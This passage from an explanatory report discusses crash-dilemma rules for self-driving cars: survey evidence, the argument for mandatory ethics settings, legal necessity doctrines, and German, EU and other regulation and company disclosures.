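A person can approve of a rule and refuse to buy a car that follows it without being a hypocrite. Someone who could turn out to be any of the five people in the running example has a selfish reason to want every car to swerve. But when she buys a car, she decides only what her own car will do, and as its passenger she is far safer if it brakes. She does best if everyone else buys a car that swerves and hers brakes. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person is tempted to benefit from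 other people's restraint without showing restraint herself.

The surveys may exaggerate how much this would affect sales. Participants had just read about a crash in which the car would kill them, perhaps with a relative beside them. A real buyer would also be thinking about price, comfort and a much larger reduction in ordinary accidents. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that such crashes have an emotional effect out of proportion to their frequency, and that early attitudes in a public debate may not last.

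Krügel and Uhl explain the greater altruism in their own survey with the example of a burning building. People are more willing to go in after a child if they have a chance of getting out alive themselves. This is plausible, and it would mean that people don't give their own safety the fixed weight that the dial requires. Someone might accept a one-in-a-million risk to spare others a slightly larger one, but refuse certain death to save ten people.

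### Can a majority justify a rule?

Awad and colleagues argue that even a rule every ethicist agreed on would achieve nothing if people disliked it so much that they refused to buy the cars or tolerate them on the road. They therefore think policymakers should know what the public prefers, though those preferences shouldn't be the main authority. *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Paulo and Kirchmair, 2025) gives public opinion a prominent place and describes striking differences between some countries' regulations and what people say they want. The chapter *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* defends the Moral Machine as a useful contribution to the debate about regulation, against some of its critics.

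Krügel and Uhl go further and suggest that software trained on the judgements of a representative sample could stand in for people's agreement to the risks that all road users impose on them. On one view, imposing those risks is acceptable only with such agreement. People would also be choosing before they knew which crash they might be in, when self-interest is less likely to distort their judgement.

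The weakness of this argument is that if 76 per cent of people approve of a sacrifice, the other 24 per cent haven't consented to it, and the person who dies may be one of them. Democracies also impose risks that some people voted against, but they usually debate the reasons first and let the losing side challenge the result, whereas a survey doesn't require anyone to defend their answers.

Krügel's dissertation sets out several other objections from the philosophical literature. Gut reactions to an artificial story may not carry over to real traffic, and most participants had little experience of self-driving cars. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) similarly warns against drawing early conclusions from such surveys. Better surveys could reduce these problems, but it is harder to answer the objection that the preferences themselves may be immoral. Bigman and Gray imagine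 a version of the Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might well reveal a racial bias, but nobody would take that as a reason to build cars that share it.

A defender of surveys can fairly reply that philosophers also rely on intuitions about invented cases, and that a few philosophers' intuitions are no more reliable than a million other people's. But philosophers at least have to give reasons that others can test. When Awad and colleagues found that visitors favoured high-status characters in their choices but equality on the sliders, they treated the first result as a bias rather than a preference that cars should follow. To decide which answer to trust, they needed a moral view that they couldn't get from the data.

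The same difficulty arises with the rules for passengers and pedestrians. Most of Bonnefon and colleagues' participants approved of a car that would sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians, but they preferred to buy one that would protect its passengers, and they tended to oppose a law requiring the sacrifice. A government that wanted to follow public opinion would have to decide which of these opinions counts. There is a good case for giving the moral judgement more weight than the buying preference, because the rule also affects pedestrians, who have no part in the sale.

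## Who should choose the rule, and what does the law allow?

Owners, manufacturers or the state could choose a car's collision rule. Contissa and colleagues' dial lets the passenger choose it. In 2017 Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued instead for a mandatory setting, one rule that the law imposes on every car, because they think people will end up less safe if they can choose for themselves.

### Why free choice could make everyone less safe

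Pan (2022) summarises their example in *Autonomous cars*. Three people are travelling in two cars, and each is equally likely to be the one riding alone. A crash must kill everyone in one of the cars. A mandatory setting that minimises deaths always sacrifices the person riding alone, so one person dies. If every car instead protects its own occupants, the pair is as likely to die as the single person, and an average of 1.5 people die. Each person's risk of dying is then 1/2, compared with 1/3 under the mandatory setting.

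Gogoll and Müller also claim that each owner does better by being selfish, whatever the others do. Their example can be extended to show this. Suppose that only one of the two cars, at random, can still steer, so its setting decides who dies. An owner named Johanna then faces these risks:

| Johanna's risk of death | Everyone else minimises deaths | Everyone else is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
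| Johanna is selfish | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The selfish setting lowers her risk by 1/6 in both columns. But if everyone chooses it, they each face a risk of 1/2 instead of the 1/3 they could have had. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Bracanović writes in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* that Gogoll and Müller expect even generous owners to switch once they realise that selfish owners are taking advantage of them.

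They propose that the government require manufacturers to follow the maxim "Minimize the harm for all people affected!", which is close to the utilitarian rule. They doubt that manufacturers would agree on such a standard on their own, because the companies are spread around the world and their customers want something else.

The argument assumes that owners care only about their own survival and that everyone is equally likely to be riding alone. The second assumption matters because a commuter who always drives alone would die in every crash like this one under the mandatory setting, but in only half of them if all cars were selfish. Gogoll and Müller note that their rule might encourage people to share cars. They also consider whether some would pay others to ride with them, but think this unlikely. They don't show that the rule benefits people who can't find a companion.

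The safety gain also comes from minimising deaths, not from using one rule for everybody. Lawlor would forbid cars to swerve if swerving would put others at risk. If every car held its course, and the single person and the pair were equally likely to be in its path, the average would again be 1.5 deaths.

### Are owners that selfish?

The dilemma is weaker if owners are less selfish than Gogoll and Müller assume, as Krügel's German survey suggests. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* describes a survey in which most respondents in Japan preferred cars that gave priority to pedestrians, while British respondents were divided.

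That survey also suggests that a mandatory setting could lead to more deaths. For each mandatory setting, fewer people said they would buy the car than said they would buy a driverless car when the question mentioned no setting. If driverless cars prevent most crashes, losing buyers could affect the number of deaths far more than the choice of rule. Suppose that, for the same amount of travel, human drivers cause 100 deaths, driverless cars with personal settings cause 10, and driverless cars with a mandatory setting cause 9.9. If driverless cars do 60 per cent of the driving under free choice, there are 46 deaths. If the mandate reduces their share to 50 per cent, there are about 55. With these figures, the mandate would increase deaths if it reduced their share by even a tenth of a percentage point.

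This is a serious objection, but the survey doesn't show that offering a choice would attract more buyers. It compared cars with a stated rule to a car with no stated rule, and being asked to choose who dies might put people off too. The drop in sales might also be temporary if driverless cars proved much safer than human drivers.

### People who never ride

Everyone in Gogoll and Müller's example is in a car. Each motorist accepts that her car might sacrifice her, and in return other cars might sacrifice their occupants to save her. Someone who only walks has nothing to offer in this exchange. Gogoll and Müller leave open whether "all people affected" should include pedestrians, who would gain nothing from the bargain if they were excluded.

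If it does include her, some motorists are worse off. In crashes like the running example, anyone who would be the passenger more than 49 per cent of the time has a better chance of survival if cars brake, and that probably includes many people who drive everywhere. They have no self-interested reason to accept a rule that makes the car swerve. A government could still impose that rule because it is fairer to pedestrians, but it would then need a moral argument as well as the game to justify it.

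*Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* describes a widely accepted liberal requirement that a mandated rule be one no member of society could reasonably reject. By that standard, pedestrians have as much say as motorists, even though they don't buy the cars.

### A rule against the passenger's conscience

Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He thinks a mandatory setting replaces a person's moral judgement with the state's when it matters most. He also thinks a popular vote wouldn't solve this, because the majority can be wrong about collisions as it can about capital punishment. He would not program cars with any rule for choosing one life over another.

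This objection gives limited support to a selfish owner. Her conscience may tell her to put her family first, but speed limits already forbid her from acting on that belief in ways that endanger other people. The objection is stronger for a passenger who would rather die than kill a stranger. With one pedestrian in the running example, a utilitarian car brakes and kills the pedestrian even if the passenger would have chosen to hit the wall. A law could avoid this by setting only an upper limit on the passenger weight. Gogoll and Müller's argument gives no reason to forbid generosity, at least when the passenger is alone.

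A car with no ethics setting still needs a default response. Hölzer thinks the car should brake by default rather than take evasive action. He points out that philosophers have never agreed on why it should be permissible to divert a trolley but not to push someone in front of it, and that Thomson eventually gave up the view that a bystander may divert it. Braking by default is easy to build and to predict, but in the running example it has the same result as the egoist rule.

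### Necessity as a justification

Contissa and colleagues invoke the necessity defence in support of their dial. Lawyers distinguish two forms of this defence. It can be a justification, which makes the act lawful, or an excuse, which clears the person of blame, perhaps because she panicked, though the act remains wrong.

The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio argues that an excuse based on panic could never cover a programmed collision, because programmers decide calmly and in advance. He therefore looks for cases in which English and American courts have treated necessity as a justification, which they have rarely done for killing.

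In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a companion who they thought was about to die anyway. The court convicted them of murder. In 2000, however, the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins. The operation was certain to kill one twin but gave the other a 94 per cent chance of survival. Without it, both would soon have died. Santoni de Sio stresses that the twin who died was preventing her sister's survival, would have died soon anyway, and died in an operation that a court had approved.

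Cars will hardly ever meet those conditions. To meet them, Santoni de Sio imagines a runaway car with a toddler inside that is about to push five other vehicles off a bridge, and a self-driving car that can prevent this by pushing the runaway off. He concludes that a programmer could not normally justify making a car kill someone who would otherwise have been safe. Destroying property to save a life could be justified, and the law might even require it.

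Passengers are a harder case, because a manufacturer owes its customers protection but also has duties to people outside the car. In *Eagle v Chambers* (2004), a driver hit a pedestrian who was walking dangerously along a dual carriageway. The judge still gave the driver the larger share of responsibility, because cars are "potentially dangerous weapons". Santoni de Sio thinks the duty not to hit pedestrians and cyclists is probably strict enough to require the passengers' deaths if a collision can't otherwise be avoided. But he hesitates to recommend programming this, because of the duty to customers, and hopes that better roads and vehicles can make such choices very unlikely. He also wants a public authority, preferably an elected one, to decide.

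He turned to the law partly to find common ground between people with different moral theories. Keeling replies in *Legal Necessity, Pareto Efficiency & Justified Killing in Autonomous Vehicle Collisions* that the answer doesn't provide that common ground. This seems right, because a utilitarian has no reason to accept a ban on hitting one bystander to save several people. They would more easily agree on cases like the conjoined twins, where the person who dies would have died soon anyway.

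### Coca-Vila's five dilemmas

The criminal lawyer Ivó Coca-Vila also starts from necessity, but reasons from German and other continental European law. He argues that each person must normally bear her own misfortune. She may shift it onto someone who is responsible for the danger, or onto an innocent person if she stands to lose something much more important than that person would. In his view, all lives count equally, and several lives don't count for more than one.

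| Car's options | Coca-Vila's answer | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Let its passenger die, or kill a pedestrian on the pavement | Let the passenger die | The pedestrian has nothing to do with the danger |
| Hit about ten young adults crossing recklessly, or kill an elderly cyclist on the hard shoulder | Hit the group | They caused the danger, and their number doesn't matter |
| Let its passenger die, or enter an emergency braking lane where two children are playing | Enter the lane | Cars with failed brakes are expected to go there |
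| Hit a careless pedestrian, or brake and kill a motorcyclist following too closely | Choose at random | Both are equally responsible |
| Kill a motorcyclist without a helmet, or slightly injure one with a helmet | Hit the rider with the helmet | A life is worth vastly more than avoiding a minor injury |

By this reasoning, if the four pedestrians in the running example had stepped out carelessly, they couldn't demand that the car kill its passenger to save them. The car would brake but not sacrifice the passenger, even if there were forty pedestrians. Santoni de Sio also relies on necessity, but his argument points the other way because he thinks a driver's duty to pedestrians holds even when they are negligent.

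The answer about the children is particularly hard to accept. A driver has reason to expect an emergency lane to be clear, but this car has already detected that it isn't. Children who don't understand what the lane is for have hardly accepted the danger. Unlike many philosophers, Coca-Vila gives engineers definite answers, but someone would have to decide the legal status of every place a car might go.

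### What Germany permits

In its 2017 report, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving put human life ahead of animals and property. It forbade distinguishing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition in an unavoidable accident. Bracanović quotes its statement that "human lives must not be 'offset' against each other" and its view that sacrificing one person to save several is impermissible.

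The commission nevertheless accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It reasoned that a program written in advance could reduce everyone's risk equally, including that of the people it later harmed. This resembles Bradley's argument about Batman and has the same weakness, because people who mostly ride and people who mostly walk don't face the same risks. The commission also held that people who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. This rule clearly protects someone on the pavement, but less clearly protects a pedestrian who has stepped into the road.

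The commission also thought it would be paternalistic for the state to prescribe a "correct" course of action in life-or-death situations. That view is easier to reconcile with a ban on certain distinctions than with a complete rule like Gogoll and Müller's.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving made only part of this binding. The car's accident-avoidance system must give the highest priority to human life and, when it has to endanger one person or another, must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* points out that the law doesn't define a personal characteristic, so it is uncertain whether a car may consider that someone is crossing illegally. It is also unclear whether a car may compare the number of lives at risk, although the commission's view and rulings by Germany's Constitutional Court suggest that the law forbids offsetting lives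 against one another. The law has no separate rule for uninvolved people. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* calls the law's treatment of these dilemmas a "(non-)regulation".

### What the European Union adds

In 2020, an expert group for the European Commission thought that regulating a car's exact behaviour in an unavoidable crash might be impossible. It recommended instead judging how a car distributes risk over all its driving, to make roads safer and protect different kinds of road user more equally. Cars might, for example, have to behave differently around cyclists and pedestrians to give them the same protection as other road users. This approach is close to that of Geisslinger and colleagues' planner.

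The EU's AI Act requires transparency, human oversight and accountability, but *According to Whose Morals?* (2025) notes that it doesn't prescribe a substantive moral rule. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles, goes further. It repeats the German ban on weighing personal characteristics and also prohibits putting the lives of people inside the vehicle ahead of the lives of people outside.

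The texts treat the three rules very differently:

| Text | Maximin | Altruist rule | Egoist rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission, 2017 | Acceptable only if it ignores age and physical condition and spares uninvolved people | Protects uninvolved people, but the commission doesn't require passengers to die for others | Forbidden if it sacrifices uninvolved people |
| German law, 2021 | Must not use personal characteristics | Not clearly addressed | Not clearly addressed |
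| EU expert group, 2020 | Shares the concern for vulnerable people, but applies to single crashes | Goes beyond equal protection | Conflicts with equal protection |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Must not use personal characteristics | Not forbidden by the clause on people inside and outside | Forbidden |

Leben's version of maximin would need changing to satisfy the bans on personal characteristics, because it allows the car to use physical facts such as age when it estimates survival. An engineer could have the car use estimates for an average pedestrian and an average passenger instead. In the running example, the car would still brake if the average pedestrian's chance of survival were 0.05 and the average passenger's were 0.01. It is debatable whether that breaks the EU's rule on people outside the car, because the program gives the passenger no priority as such, but four pedestrians die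 to spare one passenger a slightly higher risk.

The altruist rule fits the EU regulation best, since the regulation bans favouring passengers over people outside the car but not the reverse. But the car is also expected to minimise risks to its occupants, so one that accepted a passenger's certain death to spare a pedestrian a tiny risk would be hard to approve. The EU therefore appears to forbid setting the dial to a passenger weight above 1, but to leave some room below it.

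### Rules that stop at avoidable collisions

Most other regulation concerns how safe a car must be, not whom it should protect. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. That standard helps little when one careful driver might hit the wall and another might brake, because a court could well regard both as competent. The government planned to have the full system running in 2027, so the principles could still address whom a car should protect.

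The UN's Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep themselves in their lane on motorways. It requires them to avoid a collision if they can do so safely without causing another one. An unavoidable collision, as this report defines it, doesn't meet that condition, and the regulation gives no order of priority among the people at risk.

In the United States, federal vehicle safety standards don't set a collision rule. NHTSA came closest in 2016, when it asked companies to consider ethical conflicts and to develop their methods openly, with input from regulators, passengers and vulnerable road users. Compliance was voluntary, and the agency dropped the request from its guidance a year later.

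Chinese regulation has dealt more with responsibility and marketing. Shenzhen's 2022 rules on smart cars settle who is liable after a crash. Hölzer reports that after a fatal accident the national government told carmakers to stop advertising driver assistance as "smart driving" or "autonomous driving". Neither measure sets a rule for choosing between a passenger and a pedestrian.

### What the companies disclose

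At the 2016 Paris Motor Show, Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes said that if a car could save only one person with certainty, it should save the one inside. The press, including Fortune, took this as company policy. Daimler, then the parent company of Mercedes, soon denied this, saying that it had made no decision in favour of occupants and that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh human lives. The remark is therefore poor evidence that Mercedes ever sold, or planned to sell, an egoist car.

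Researchers have kept using the reported policy as an example. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (2019) asks what would happen if several Mercedes cars made a joint decision. If the policy applied to the whole fleet, the cars might sacrifice the passenger in one Mercedes to save two in another. A customer who had bought the car because it would protect its own passengers would probably not have expected that.

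Other companies have said less. In *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021) examined 86 business and technical reports from 29 companies with permits to test self-driving cars in California. More than half of the 238 academic articles they reviewed mentioned the trolley problem, but none of the company reports addressed such dilemmas directly, though a few hinted at them. The companies wrote instead about following traffic rules, avoiding collisions and helping investigators after a crash. Martinho and colleagues interpret this as a strategy for keeping legal liability low.

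The study left out companies' blog posts and web articles, and the documents it examined date from 2020 or earlier. Since then, the robotaxi operator Waymo has published detailed comparisons between its crash rates and those of human drivers, including crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. These figures are much more useful to the public than a slogan about saving the passenger, but they don't show whether the software uses a passenger weight, a maximin rule or any other order of priority. A fleet could injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do and still favour its passengers whenever it couldn't protect both. To enforce the EU's ban on that preference, regulators would have to examine the planning software or test it in simulated collisions.
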